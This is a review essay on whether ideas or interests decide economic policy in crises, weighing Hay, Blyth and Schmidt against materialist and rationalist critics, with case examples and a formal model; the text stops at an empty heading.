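# Do ideas or interests decide the outcome of crises? The case against constructivist political economy, and the replies

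## What the dispute is about

Constructivist political economy is an approach in political science to explaining how economic policy changes, especially in a crisis. Constructivists hold that people first have to work out what has gone wrong, that more than one account usually fits the facts, and that the account that wins acceptance largely determines the policy. Colin Hay and Mark Blyth are the best-known constructivists writing on economic crises. Vivien Schmidt has developed a related approach, discursive institutionalism, which pays more attention to how people persuade one another. Critics of all three think that powerful interests, and governments' dependence on them, determine the policy, and that the account of the crisis is then used to justify it.

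### Debt or growth

Britain after the 2008 financial crisis illustrates the dispute. A housing bubble had burst, banks had stopped lending to one another, the economy had gone into recession and the government was borrowing heavily. Hay pointed out in *The British Growth Crisis* (2013) that these events could be called either a crisis of debt or a crisis of growth. The logical response to a crisis of debt is to cut public spending until government borrowing falls, but in a crisis of growth those cuts take demand out of an economy already short of it. The choice also affects who loses, since spending cuts fall mainly on people who work for the state or rely on its services, whereas a new growth model would presumably have hurt the lenders and property owners who had done well out of the old one.

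Hay prefers the growth reading, which holds that British growth since the early 1990s had depended on households borrowing against rising house prices and spending the money. When prices fell, the spending stopped and tax receipts dropped, and this lost revenue accounted for most of the government's deficit. Hay's figures give the reading some support. Between 2000 and 2007 British house prices roughly doubled after inflation, and mortgage debt grew by about three quarters relative to national income. In Germany prices hardly moved and mortgage debt shrank relative to income. But French house prices rose as fast as British ones, and France went into recession later, among the countries that Hay thinks caught the crisis from abroad. The figures leave room for argument, which is more consistent with Hay's general point about crises than with Hay's confidence about this one.

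Supporters of the debt reading also had a case. Prospect's *Same problem, different answers* credited the deficit plan with winning the confidence of financial markets, citing the very low interest rates on British government bonds. According to The Nation's *Sound Bites for a Sick Britain*, members of Parliament answered questions about the economy with two-word slogans, "growth strategy" on one side and "deficit reduction" on the other.

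### Interests, ideas and two kinds of power

An actor's interests are what it stands to gain or lose from a policy. For example, a bank that funds its lending mostly with borrowed money stands to lose, at least in the short run, from a rule that makes it use more of its shareholders' money. The dispute is partly about whether an observer can infer an actor's interests from its economic position in this way.

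Ideas are beliefs that guide what actors want and do. They can be causal, such as the belief that spending cuts deepen a recession, or normative, such as the belief that a government should live within its means.

A crisis narrative presents separate failures as one crisis with a named cause, and so points to a remedy. Hay's favourite example is the Winter of Discontent, the wave of British strikes in 1978–79 against a government limit on pay rises set at about half the rate of inflation. In the British Academy's summary of Hay's account, the narrative was that trade unions were holding an overloaded state to ransom, and that the state had got into this condition by relying on worn-out Keynesian methods, which use public spending and borrowing to keep up demand. Anyone who accepted this narrative already knew roughly that the remedy was to curb the unions and give up Keynesian policy.

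Power in this dispute is either structural or instrumental. Structural power is the influence that a firm or sector has, with little need to lobby, because governments depend on its investment, credit or presence. British banks had it in 2008. Hay writes that finance was so large a part of the economy that the government had little option but to stand behind the whole sector. The National Audit Office later put the government's commitments at £850 billion. Instrumental power is influence gained through lobbying, donations, access and personal ties. For example, one of those banks, once safe, might hire a former Treasury official to talk ministers out of a new rule.

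### Hay: how a narrative selects a policy

Hay's *Good in a crisis* (2016) gives the fullest statement of the constructivist position. It starts with a ten-euro note, a piece of paper that works as money only because people treat it as money. Nobody can turn it into a twenty by wishing, but it would stop being money if everyone forgot what it was. According to Hay, governments and recessions are also real but exist only through shared understanding.

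Hay argues that people act on their interpretation of their situation, because they have no other access to it. An economy in trouble produces many symptoms, such as failing banks, unemployment and a growing deficit, and each fits more than one account. A crisis narrative removes this ambiguity by presenting them all as symptoms of a single crisis of a particular kind. When one narrative prevails over its rivals, it narrows the range of responses that officials and voters regard as reasonable. Those responses change what happens next, so the narrative becomes part of the history of the crisis. He also holds that the facts limit which narratives are credible.

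In a lecture of March 2010, published as *Pathology Without Crisis?* (2011), Hay reserved the word "crisis" for moments of decisive intervention and doubted that Britain was in one. Britain had the economic damage but lacked the "ideational cue", since no one had an alternative to the broken growth model. In *Treating the Symptom Not the Condition* (2013), Hay judged that the debt account, which reinforced existing economic thinking, had at last become the settled one.

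If economic damage counts as a crisis only once people have narrated it as one and acted on that narrative, then "crises are constructed" is true by definition, and evidence cannot test it. The narrower claim worth testing is that the same damage would have led to a different policy if a different narrative had won.

Hay also denies that narratives are excuses people make up afterwards. He argues this most clearly in *The Moment when 'Then' became 'Now'* (2015), a review of two histories of the Winter of Discontent. Both historians, John Shepherd and Tara Martin Lopez, treated the myth of that winter as something imposed on the events later and established by the Conservatives' 1979 election campaign. Hay replies that people experienced the strikes in those terms at the time, and that this partly shaped the course the strikes took. This is a fair correction to the historians but a weaker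 reply to the critics, because a politician can make up an excuse during events as easily as afterwards.

The deepest disagreement concerns interests. Hay treats them as perceptions of which futures would be good for oneself and the people one cares about, so they vary among people in the same position and may conflict within one person. Knowing that someone is a banker does not tell an analyst what that person will want. Hay also argues that people act from motives other than self-interest, including habit, duty and altruism. This view requires redefining power as the capacity to settle an ambiguous situation authoritatively, so that others accept one's reading of it. Critics can reasonably object that if the powerful are by definition those whose narrative wins, power cannot also explain why it won. Analysts would still have to establish whether the winners had better arguments or more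 money.

### Blyth: from uncertainty to institutions

Blyth reaches a similar position in *Great Transformations* (2002) through an argument about uncertainty. The book covers two upheavals in Sweden and the United States. In the 1930s, labour demanded that the state protect people from markets, and in the 1970s, business turned against the institutions that resulted.

The argument relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player faces risk, because the odds are known even though the result is not. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, and people may not even know what sort of event they are in. For a manufacturer whose sales had collapsed in 1931, lower wages would cut costs, but higher wages across the economy would give customers more money to spend. The firm's position in the economy is clear, but it does not settle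 which of these is in the firm's interest, because that depends on what is causing the slump, which the manufacturer does not know.

So for Blyth ideas have to come first. An economic theory lets actors say what caused the slump and what they would gain from a given way of ending it. A shared diagnosis then makes possible a coalition, which is a set of organised actors who act together for a policy, whether or not they have the same reasons. Its members use the same ideas as weapons against existing institutions, which they blame for the slump, and then as a blueprint for new ones. Once the new institutions are running, the ideas behind them become conventions and keep expectations stable until the next crisis.

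Blyth disagrees with other political scientists about the place of ideas in this sequence. In the theory chapter, *A Theory of Institutional Change* (2002), Blyth complains that the main rival schools use ideas only as "fillers", to patch a problem that their theories of institutions could not solve. In a later article, *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet* (2003), Blyth extends the complaint to interests, arguing that they are much less ready-made as explanations than most of the discipline assumes.

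It is unclear how far the sequence holds. The publisher's summary of *Great Transformations* describes business in the 1970s as among those who had benefited least from the post-war order, which sounds much like an interest that anyone could identify from a balance sheet. If firms knew they were losing, they may have used ideas to decide which institutions to attack and what to replace them with, but not to recognise that they had a grievance. Ideas would still have had a real effect in that case, though a smaller one than the theory claims.

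### Schmidt: who has to be persuaded

Neither of these accounts covers who talks to whom in much detail. Schmidt's *Discursive Institutionalism* (2008) focuses on this question and distinguishes two kinds of discourse. Coordinative discourse takes place among the people who make policy: civil servants, elected officials, experts, organised interests and activists trying to agree on what to do. Communicative discourse takes place between political actors and the public, and is about whether the policy is necessary and right.

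What policymakers say to each other can differ from what they tell the public. Schmidt cites Tony Blair, who as prime minister accepted the substance of a European "army" in negotiations with other governments, then denied in public that it was one after the tabloid press raised the alarm. Sometimes policymakers barely discuss a policy in public, because they fear the reaction or because the subject, such as banking reform, is too technical to hold people's attention. Officials can therefore accept a narrative that the public does not, so evidence about one audience is weak evidence about the other.

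Political institutions affect which audience matters more. In Britain and France, where a single authority takes most decisions, Schmidt finds that governments consult little and then have to explain a great deal to voters. In Germany and Italy, where many bodies share authority, persuasion takes place mostly among the negotiators, and leaders keep their public statements vague to avoid upsetting the compromises. The United States has a good deal of both kinds of persuasion, and they often work against each other.

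Schmidt also accepts that bad ideas sometimes win and that a successful discourse may be manipulative or false. Schmidt doesn't draw a sharp line between persuasion and bargaining either, since people often argue in defence of their interests. These concessions make the approach more believable, but they also bring it closer to the critics' position.

### The rationalization objection

The objection is that crisis narratives justify outcomes which interests and power had already set. It comes in two versions.

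In the materialist version, economic dependence decides the outcome of a crisis. A government that needs banks to keep lending and investors to keep buying its bonds will adopt policies that keep them willing to do so. Narratives that support other policies may appeal to professors and even voters, but no government can act on them for long. Ministers may sincerely believe the whole debt account, but they hold office and continue their policy because their beliefs happen to suit the people on whom the state depends.

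In the rationalist version, actors who know what they want decide the outcome of a crisis. When a banking crisis comes, a party that has favoured a smaller state for thirty years picks the available story that calls for a smaller state. The story helps the party win votes and hold its supporters together, but it does not change the party's aims.

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Hay, who writes that the debt account caught on in Britain partly because it was unthreatening, required no change in economic thinking and fitted the free-market leanings of recent governments. According to a commentary published by the British Academy, the crisis went from a banking crisis to a fiscal crisis to a sovereign debt crisis, while the government broadly kept to the market-led model of its predecessors. If the policy framework stayed in place through two changes in the crisis's name, the name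 does not seem to be what kept it there.

The British record is also a problem for the critics. According to Hay, the coalition that took office in 2010 at first talked much tougher than it acted: its emergency budget postponed spending cuts that were already planned, and the larger programme of cuts went ahead more slowly than announced. That is hard to reconcile with a simple materialist story in which bond investors demanded immediate cuts. One could reply that investors wanted only tough talk, but that would mean the talk had an effect.

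The two versions of the objection also make different predictions. If dependence on lenders decides policy, left-wing and right-wing governments that rely equally on the same lenders should adopt much the same policy, whereas if known goals decide it, their policies should diverge. Evidence against one version can therefore support the other, so constructivists who refute the materialist still have to answer the rationalist. Critics have challenged constructivists on institutions as well as interests, as Stephen Bell did in an exchange with Schmidt.

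### An older quarrel

Economists were arguing about this long before constructivism had a name. John Maynard Keynes ended *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) by claiming that people greatly exaggerate the power of vested interests compared with the gradual encroachment of ideas. He called it gradual because he thought few people in public life take up new theories after about thirty, so the ideas in force at any moment tend to be old. He was describing change over generations, which leaves open what happens in the first months of a crisis.

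Milton Friedman, who disagreed with Keynes about most things, described a faster way for ideas to affect policy. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas "lying around". He thought economists should develop alternatives and keep them alive until politicians needed them. Constructivists and their critics can both accept nearly all of this, because Friedman does not say who chooses among the several ideas that are usually available.

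George Stigler, Friedman's colleague at Chicago, had no such hopes for the profession. In *Do Economists Matter?* (1976) he argued that economists have very little influence on the societies they live in. His test case was Britain's move to free trade in grain in the 1840s, which historians often credit to the campaigner Richard Cobden and the prime minister Robert Peel. Stigler thought the change would have come without their talents, because agriculture was in decline and manufacturing and commerce were growing. This example illustrates the rationalization objection. Its weakness, shared by most such examples, is that no one can observe what would have happened without Cobden.

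### Four things an idea might be doing

This weakness is called observational equivalence, which means that two rival explanations predict the same facts, so those facts cannot show which is right. For example, Hay and Stigler both expect a British government with free-market leanings to adopt the debt account and announce spending cuts. Getting further requires asking what the idea contributes, and there are at least four possibilities.

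Ideas may only justify policies that interests have already decided. If so, the policy would have been the same without the narrative, and if this narrative had failed, its users would have found another. We would then expect internal papers to show that ministers settled on cuts before anyone had framed the problem as debt, or we would expect the public reasons to have changed while the cuts stayed.

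Narratives may instead serve as a coordination device. Two people who lose each other in a strange city both head for the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Game theorists call such a place a focal point. Similarly, members of a coalition may know what they want and find several policies acceptable, but need a way to settle on one. The narrative then affects which policy they choose without changing their aims, and only among policies they would have accepted anyway.

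Blyth's theory depends on the stronger claim that ideas define interests. A manufacturer in 1931 would want lower wages if he believed one theory of the slump and higher wages if he believed another. If ideas do define interests, similar firms in similar positions should ask for different policies where different theories prevail, and a firm's demands should change when its beliefs do, without any prior change in its circumstances.

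Finally, an idea may be an independent cause, changing what people do while their interests, and their own view of those interests, stay the same. An official may think a rule is wrong, or expect it to fail, and so decide differently from a colleague who faces identical incentives. Schmidt also describes politicians who never change their preferences but feel bound to follow through on arguments they once accepted in public. Researchers usually establish such a cause by first ruling out the alternatives and then using process tracing, which means following the steps of a decision through documents and interviews. Schmidt's example is Craig Parsons's work on European integration, which first shows where explanations from interests and institutions fail, and then traces how one generation of French leaders built its ideas about Europe into institutions that constrained the next.

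## Objections to the constructivist account and the replies

Many of the theoretical objections to constructivism amount to the claim that interests or power shape the ideas, so explanations based on interests succeed where Parsons found that they fail. Other critics accuse constructivists of neglecting institutions or making claims that no evidence could refute.

### Do sponsors choose the ideas?

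The simplest objection is that producing and spreading ideas costs money. Economists need salaries, think tanks need offices, and a theory that nobody publishes or repeats will not reach a minister in time for a crisis. The people who can pay for this are mostly firms and rich individuals, and they pay for ideas that suit them. The ideas available in a crisis therefore reflect the interests of their funders, and those interests have already shaped the outcome by the time a government chooses among the ideas.

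Blyth's own history offers evidence for this, since it shows firms with a grievance paying for arguments in both the United States and Sweden. *Great Transformations* describes American firms in the 1970s funding think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute. In Sweden, the employers' federation campaigned for market reforms after the unions proposed funds that would gradually have taken ownership of large companies.

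Blyth replies that a sponsor first has to know what suits it, and it cannot work this out from its place in the economy alone. Suppose that investors are selling a country's currency and a carmaker there is deciding which economists to fund. A devaluation would make its cars cheaper abroad. It would also raise the price of imported parts and the cost of repaying dollar loans, and it might set off wage claims that cancel the advantage. The carmaker's accounts list its exports, parts and debts, but the net effect depends on how the whole economy responds, so the firm needs some economic theory before it can tell which ideas to sponsor.

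An analyst can easily reason in a circle here, inferring from the carmaker's funding of devaluation's supporters that devaluation was in its interest, and then citing that interest to explain the funding. In his review *Much Ado about Ideas* (1995), the political scientist John Kurt Jacobsen traced the revival of research on ideas to the related problem that models based on rational interests could not explain particular policies without extra assumptions.

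The reply works only where the effects of a policy are uncertain. A cigarette company does not need a theory of the economy to know that a tobacco tax will hurt it, and a bank about to fail knows that it wants a rescue. Blyth's argument therefore covers only some of the decisions in a crisis. It also leaves open where the carmaker got its belief. If its directors learned their economics from commentators whom other firms had paid, a critic can raise the same objection about the source of that belief, and can keep going further back. Research can still establish the order of events over a particular period, such as whether firms changed their view of their interests before or after the sponsored material reached them.

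Giving up fixed interests also makes behaviour harder to predict. If interests follow from position, an analyst can predict what a working-class voter or a senior civil servant will do. Hay thinks analysts make the assumption mainly for this convenience, and objects that it leaves no room for people to choose. A critic could reply that the assumption is crude but right often enough to keep. How often it is right is a factual question that the constructivists' philosophical arguments do not settle.

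### Why one narrative wins

Constructivists argue that the same crisis supports several narratives. If so, fit with the facts cannot explain why one narrative wins, because its rivals fit too. Materialists say that power determines which one wins.

The British state theorist Bob Jessop, who accepts a good deal of constructivism, has worked this out most fully, borrowing three stages from evolutionary biology. The first is variation, when a crisis unsettles the usual accounts and many new ones appear, since anyone can offer one. The second is selection, when parties, newspapers and ministries take up a few of them and ignore the rest. The last is retention, when the very few people with the power to do so build the surviving account into laws, budgets and routines. Jessop thinks meaning and argument matter most at the beginning and material factors most at the end.

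British policy after 2008 fits this sequence fairly well. Academics, unions, bankers and protesters all had their own accounts of the crash. In 2010 the new coalition government set targets for the deficit and the debt, and created the Office for Budget Responsibility to judge whether it was on course to meet them. From then on, even a chancellor who privately doubted the account that blamed debt had to answer questions about the debt twice a year.

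Ronen Palan's *A world of their making* (2000) makes a harsher case against constructivists in international relations, chiefly Alexander Wendt and Nicholas Onuf, though it does not discuss Hay or Blyth. Wendt holds that shared ideas, more than material forces, determine how states relate to one another and what they want. Palan objects that these writers assert the primacy of norms without proving it. He considers it legitimate but not very illuminating to answer that material interests matter more, and asks instead why social constructions vary. If people make their societies by interacting, why did some make feudalism and others capitalism or slavery, and why do so many put up with arrangements they think unjust? Saying that interaction produced all of these does not explain any one of them. Palan compares this to the general laws of thermodynamics, which do not fully explain how clouds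 form.

Palan also argues that Wendt, by giving states certain "corporate" interests that exist before they deal with other states, restores the familiar picture his theory was supposed to remove, in which power and interest drive world politics. This criticism does not apply to Hay, who does not give states such interests, but the question about selection does. Hay calls success in narrating a crisis "an index of political power", which an analyst can use to recognise the powerful but not to explain what their power consists of.

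Martin Carstensen and Vivien Schmidt have tried to fill this gap. They complain that discursive institutionalists tend to confuse the claim that ideas matter with the claim that ideas have power. Carstensen and Schmidt (2016), in *Power through, over and in ideas*, define ideational power as the capacity to influence what other people believe, about facts or about right and wrong, by using ideas. It takes three forms:

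- Power through ideas is persuasion. A chancellor who convinces a doubtful colleague that government borrowing caused the slump has used it.
- Power over ideas means imposing some ideas and keeping others out of policymaking. The same chancellor might leave Keynesian economists off every advisory committee.
- Power in ideas exists when an outlook, or the institutions built on it, limits what people even consider. If everyone at the meeting assumes that a government's budget works like a household's, nobody has to exclude the Keynesians.

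Constructivists who invoke power over ideas concede most of the objection. In Boston University's *Vivien Schmidt on Understanding Power Through Ideas and Discourse* (2026), an interview about her latest book, Schmidt gave two examples of it, media in an authoritarian regime that carry a single narrative and neoliberal economists intent on austerity who don't listen to alternatives. The regime can do this because it controls the broadcasters and the police, and the economists can do it when they hold the posts that matter. In both cases the power rests on something other than an idea, and a materialist could have predicted who had it. Power in ideas is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the outlook became established. Jessop would probably put most of it under retention, where material factors dominate.

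Power through ideas does contradict the objection, because it requires that people changed their minds when they could have refused. The scheme therefore turns part of a philosophical dispute into a factual one. An official persuaded by colleagues should keep defending the policy in private and after the pressure has gone, while one who was merely overruled should drop it at the first opportunity.

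Materialists also have to explain why powerful people spend so much on persuasion if power settles the outcome. They can answer that persuasion is cheaper than force, but that is true only if it convinces some of its audience.

### Ideas as a way of agreeing

Rationalists can give ideas a role without giving up fixed interests. Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane did so in *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), a collection of case studies. They start by assuming that self-interest and power explain what governments do, and they credit ideas only with what this leaves unexplained. They describe ideas as road maps for people who are unsure how to reach their goals, as focal points when several agreements are possible, and as beliefs that continue to affect policy after becoming part of an institution.

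The focal-point argument is the most damaging of these to constructivism. If a prominent idea only helps governments choose among agreements they would all accept, there is no reason to think that ideas shape what governments want.

Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast applied this argument to the European single market. In the 1980s the member governments wanted freer trade with one another, but they could have organised it in several ways and could not foresee every dispute. They settled on mutual recognition, the principle that each country generally admits goods that meet another member's rules. The principle came from a 1979 case about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant drink that Germany kept out because its law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol. The European Court of Justice ruled that Germany needed a good reason to exclude a product lawfully sold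 in France. Garrett and Weingast argue that governments chose mutual recognition because it was prominent and the court could apply it to new disputes, although other principles could also have worked.

Stephen Krasner doubts that finding an agreement is usually the hard part. His *Global Communications and National Power* examines broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and satellite observation of other countries. States mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements at which no state can do better without another doing worse. For example, everyone loses if radio stations interfere with one another, but a rule that gives each frequency to its first user favours rich countries, while one that reserves some for latecomers favours poor countries. Krasner explains the results by the states' interests and relative power. Where states disagreed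 on principles and some could act alone, as in broadcasting across borders, they reached no general agreement.

Krasner's chapter in Goldstein and Keohane's collection is about the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which textbooks often treat as the origin of the sovereign state. He was equally sceptical, arguing that rulers used ideas about sovereignty mainly to justify what they were already doing.

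Krasner's stress on who gains is also the best reply to the coordination argument. If the possible agreements benefit different people, whatever picks one of them decides who benefits. Mutual recognition suits firms in lightly regulated countries, which can sell abroad without changing their products, and it exposes firms under stricter rules to cheaper competition at home. A single European standard would have favoured the firms that already met it. If the Cassis ruling tipped governments towards mutual recognition, an idea moved money from some firms to others while every government's goals stayed the same. Constructivists can therefore claim that ideas had an effect without showing that anyone's interests changed.

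The question of who chose the focal point remains. The Cassis case began with a complaint by a German importer, and the court ruled on it six years before the governments negotiated the single market, so a strong state is unlikely to have arranged the ruling for those talks. But the governments could have ignored it. If France and Germany preferred mutual recognition anyway, the ruling made little difference.

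Focal points also have a limited effect, which can be defined more exactly with formal models. A government will accept the prominent option only if it expects to lose more than it gains by holding out for a better one. Delay is damaging in a banking crisis, so a ready-made narrative may strongly influence the outcome when the members of a coalition are in a hurry and don't much mind which policy they get. If one option would ruin some of them, they will hold out however well known it is. This effect is real, but it is weaker than the one Blyth claims, which is that people rely on ideas to work out what their interests are.

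### Do institutions disappear into talk?

The next objection comes from historical institutionalists, who explain policy largely by the rules and organisations that earlier decisions left behind, rather than by interests alone. Constructivists complain that this school cannot explain change because it gives people so little freedom to act. Bell (2011), in *Do We Really Need a New 'Constructivist Institutionalism' to Explain Institutional Change?*, considers the complaint exaggerated. In Bell's version of historical institutionalism, people interpret their situation and act with "bounded discretion", and institutions can enable them as well as constrain them. Bell's examples come mainly from Australian politics. If historical institutionalism can absorb what is useful in constructivism, a separate constructivist approach is unnecessary.

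A more serious objection underlies this one, and it is aimed above all at Schmidt. Bell reads her as treating institutions as contexts of meaning inside people's heads. But if an institution consists only of what people think, it cannot constrain them once they change their minds, and constructivists cannot explain why many people win an argument and still fail. For example, a finance minister who persuades the whole cabinet that interest rates are too high still cannot lower them if the law leaves the decision to an independent central bank.

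Bell also draws on a disagreement among constructivists, citing Hay's warning that Blyth's view of crises as moments of uncertainty may make the crisis "something of a black box". Hay argues that uncertainty explains why people need a new account, but not how they arrive at one.

Schmidt (2012), in *A Curious Constructivism*, answered that institutions both constrain people and enable them to act. She also pointed to her comparisons of political systems, in which institutions affect who has to persuade whom. If that is right, institutions cannot be just talk, because they are part of the explanation before anyone speaks. Bell had used a book by John Campbell against Blyth, but Schmidt noted that the book praises Blyth highly and that Campbell has called his own work discursive institutionalist.

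Schmidt also challenged Bell's reliance on research about gradual institutional change, citing work on public budgets by Bryan Jones and colleagues. In every case they studied, they found that most yearly changes were tiny and a few were very large, which rules out the standard model of small, steady adjustment. This counts against explaining change mainly by accumulation. But it does not show that ideas caused the large changes, since wars and elections would produce the same pattern.

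In a reply the same year, Bell argued that Schmidt still treated institutions as little more than a background to what people think and say. He preferred to study how people, ideas and institutions shape one another over time.

Hay gives a more ambitious answer, claiming that constructivism was institutionalist from the start. He bases this on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern activities that would exist anyway, as speed limits govern driving. Constitutive rules create the activity. They have the form "X counts as Y in C", as when a cross on a piece of paper counts as a vote in a particular election. A voter who later regrets the choice cannot undo it by thinking differently, so a thing can exist only by agreement and still bind each of the people who agree. The central bank's independence works the same way. It depends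 on what judges, traders and officials accept, but the minister cannot cancel it alone.

Hay weakens this answer by adding that large institutions such as the state are at best "as if real". In his view they are abstractions that help analysts make sense of many separate practices, and only the practices are real. Bell could fairly respond that the abstraction still seems to constrain the minister. In practice they disagree less than their language suggests, since both would say that the minister cannot cut interest rates on Monday and that a parliamentary majority could change the law by the summer.

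They differ more over where a researcher should look first. Suppose two central banks with the same legal powers face the same slump, and one buys government bonds while officials at the other think this improper. The difference lies in how officials read their powers. If officials at both banks want to buy bonds but only one bank's statute allows it, the formal rules explain the difference. Bell and Andrew Hindmoor have since tested Bell's version of the argument on banks.

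Oscar Larsson makes almost the opposite complaint, that Hay and Schmidt do not treat ideas as structural enough. In Larsson's view, they turn ideas into properties of individual minds and neglect the ideas built into shared practices. An official who fills in a standard spending form applies a theory of public finance, even if they have never thought about it. If ideas were only private thoughts, people could change an institution just by thinking differently about it.

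Hay (2017), in *The Interdependence of Intra- and Inter-Subjectivity in Constructivist Institutionalism*, agrees that this would be a defect but denies that his account has it, because anything socially constructed depends on agreement between people and so can never be purely private. He uses himself as an example. He is a white, male professor on the public payroll, and each of these descriptions suggests a different interest and different allies. Unions and parties compete to make one description seem the most important, and Hay weighs their appeals against earlier disappointments. The resulting interest is his own, but he
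forms it mostly from material that other people supplied.

This answers Larsson but makes the materialist objection harder to answer. If people in the same position are not interchangeable, one might expect opinions within an industry to vary widely, and often they don't. Hay could say that trade associations and unions have taught their members to see themselves in the same way, while a materialist would say that the members have the same interests. Both explanations predict that bankers will express similar opinions.

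### Can anyone test the thesis?

That last example raises the objection that constructivism may be impossible to test. An analyst looks at a policy, finds a narrative that would justify it, and reports that this narrative won. Because every crisis supports several narratives, one of them will nearly always fit the policy. No policy could then count as evidence against the approach, so the approach could not explain why governments chose one policy over another.

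Hay accepts part of this. In the reply to Larsson, Hay writes that claims about what kinds of things exist contain no readily testable propositions, and declines to present constructivism as better than approaches with other starting points. This defends the philosophy but does not support the claim that the debt account changed British policy, which is causal and needs evidence.

The problem is observational equivalence, which a small table makes easier to see. Either the people who gain from spending cuts or the people who lose from them can be the stronger side, and either the debt account or the growth account can become the accepted one. In its simplest form, the interest-based theory predicts that policy will follow the stronger side, while the constructivist theory predicts that it will follow the accepted account.

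| | Debt account accepted | Growth account accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Gainers from cuts are stronger** | Interests: cuts. Ideas: cuts. | Interests: cuts. Ideas: more spending. |
| **Losers from cuts are stronger** | Interests: more spending. Ideas: cuts. | Interests: more spending. Ideas: more spending. |

The two theories predict the same outcome in the top left and bottom right boxes, so cases there cannot show which is right, however many we collect. A government that faces nervous lenders, accepts the debt account and cuts spending, for example, belongs in the top left. Only cases in the other two boxes can test the theories against each other. If governments in the top right usually spend more and those in the bottom left usually cut, ideas have an effect that the balance of interests does not explain. If those in the top right usually cut and those in the bottom left usually spend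 more, the narratives did not affect the outcome.

There may be few informative cases, in which the prevailing narrative does not favor the stronger side, and each camp has an explanation for that. Critics will say that the stronger side chooses the narrative. Constructivists will say that a successful narrative recruits supporters and so makes its side stronger. The most useful cases are therefore those in which something unrelated to the balance of interests changes the narrative, such as a scandal that discredits its chief advocate or a court ruling on a different matter.

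Researchers also have to measure interests and the accepted narrative before they look at the policy. They can infer interests from balance sheets or from what a group demanded before the crisis, and the accepted narrative from opinion polls, newspapers or officials' private papers, depending on whose acceptance is supposed to matter. If "accepted" means only that the government acted on the narrative, the top right can never contain a government that cut spending, and the constructivist account will be true by definition.

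Changes over time can also help distinguish the accounts. They would favour the critics if power passed from one side to the other and policy followed while the accepted narrative stayed the same. They would favour the constructivists if policy changed after a new narrative won, with no prior shift in who was strong or what they stood to gain. They would favour Garrett and Weingast if policy followed the narrative when the stronger side had little at stake in the choice, but not when the stakes were high.

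Albert Yee's review of the methods then in use, *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies* (1996), shows that even good evidence of this kind has gaps. Yee begins with Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's finding that when American public opinion changed, policy moved the same way within a year in 66 per cent of their cases. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion was an important cause, but Yee objects that a correlation cannot establish this. If a bank failure turns both voters and ministers against the banks, opinion and policy will move together even though neither influenced the other.

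A more careful method is to work out what a person's beliefs imply and check whether the decision matches. Yuen Foong Khong applied this method to American decisions on Vietnam in the 1960s. Officials often compared Vietnam with Korea, where China had entered the war as American troops approached its border. Khong concluded that the comparison led them to choose gradual escalation over the harshest options. Yee points out that the officials also feared a nuclear war with China and the Soviet Union and did not want to call up the reserves. Either reason might have made them just as cautious even if they had never thought of Korea.

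Yee also doubts process tracing, arguing that a list of the steps between a belief and a decision does not show how the belief caused anyone to take them. He wants researchers to identify the mechanism through which ideas work. That is reasonable, but he undervalues how well documents can rule out a rival explanation. George Ball, the under secretary of state, also feared a war with China, but he thought Vietnam looked more like the French defeat there in 1954 than like Korea, and he advised getting out. Ball may have picked the comparison to support a view he already held, so his case does not prove Khong right, but it does show that fear of a wider war was not enough to produce gradual escalation.

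Schmidt's own position has broadened over the years. Schmidt (2026), *The Power of Ideas and Discourse in Political Analysis*, surveys the whole range of research on ideas and argues for methodological pluralism, with people's ideas and their exchanges with one another at the centre. In the Boston University interview, she says that she does not want political scientists to abandon rationalist or older institutionalist methods, but argues that these cannot explain change unless researchers also study ideas.

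This is easier to defend than the view Bell attacked, but it can make the testing problem worse. Schmidt describes neoliberalism as a public philosophy that took hold around 1980 and survived repeated crises until recently. We would expect this if the idea were powerful, but also if the same firms and investors had remained dominant throughout.

Her account of populism raises a similar difficulty. She attributes the success of populists to charismatic messengers, us-versus-them messages, social and billionaire-owned media, and a milieu of economic and cultural discontent. All four probably matter, but the list includes both persuasion and ownership, so a populist victory fits her account whichever of them caused it. Separating their effects would require comparing places with similar discontent and similar media, only some of which have a charismatic messenger. Parsons applied the same logic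 to individuals, comparing leaders who faced the same pressures but held different beliefs.

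## Formal models of ideas and interests

Economists have approached the dispute differently, by writing down a complete model of a political decision and checking whether interests alone can determine the outcome. They use rational-choice models, in which each actor picks the option that best serves its aims. The rationalist critics use the same method, so they would find it hard to dismiss any role for ideas found in these models.

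### Where the ideas are in the model

The economist Dani Rodrik made the basic argument in 2014. In the usual problem of political economy, an actor such as a ruling elite chooses its actions, *a*, to

maximise U(αc)

subject to φ(a, c; θ) ≤ 0 and α = g(a, c; θ).

Here *c* is the total amount available for private consumption and α is the share the elite can take, so the elite gets αc. U measures how much the elite values αc, though the elite may value other things too. The first constraint, φ, describes the economy and limits how much consumption is possible given what the elite does. The second, *g*, describes politics, meaning how the elite's actions and the state of the economy determine the elite's share. θ stands for whatever the elite has to take as given, such as the world price of oil.

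Rodrik accepts that actors behave rationally, but argues that every part of the problem they solve depends on ideas. U depends on what the elite thinks its purpose is. French nobles in the seventeenth century may have wanted honour and glory as much as money. The elite also responds to constraints only as it understands them. An autocrat who thinks people cannot avoid a tax will raise it as high as possible, while an equally greedy one who expects evasion or revolt will keep it lower. Experience need not settle such disagreements. When unemployment jumps, a Keynesian may conclude that monetary policy is too tight, while a monetarist may conclude that it is so loose that fear of inflation is discouraging employers from hiring.

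These two points restate Hay and Blyth's arguments in symbols. Rodrik's main contribution concerns *a*, the list of possible actions. Unlike shoppers, who choose among existing goods, politicians can invent policies, and a modeller who writes down a short list assumes that they won't.

Power explains why an elite gets a large share of the economy, but not why it so often keeps the whole economy poor when it could take a large share of a rich one. Economists usually explain this by assuming either that the winners from a reform cannot compensate the losers, or that growth would strengthen the elite's rivals. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the second assumption to explain why some European rulers blocked industry in the nineteenth century. Rodrik replies that both explanations assume limits on the strategies an elite can think of. German landowners allied with the new industrialists,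 and Japan's rulers had the state direct industrialisation, and both elites kept much of their power.

### Reform without losers

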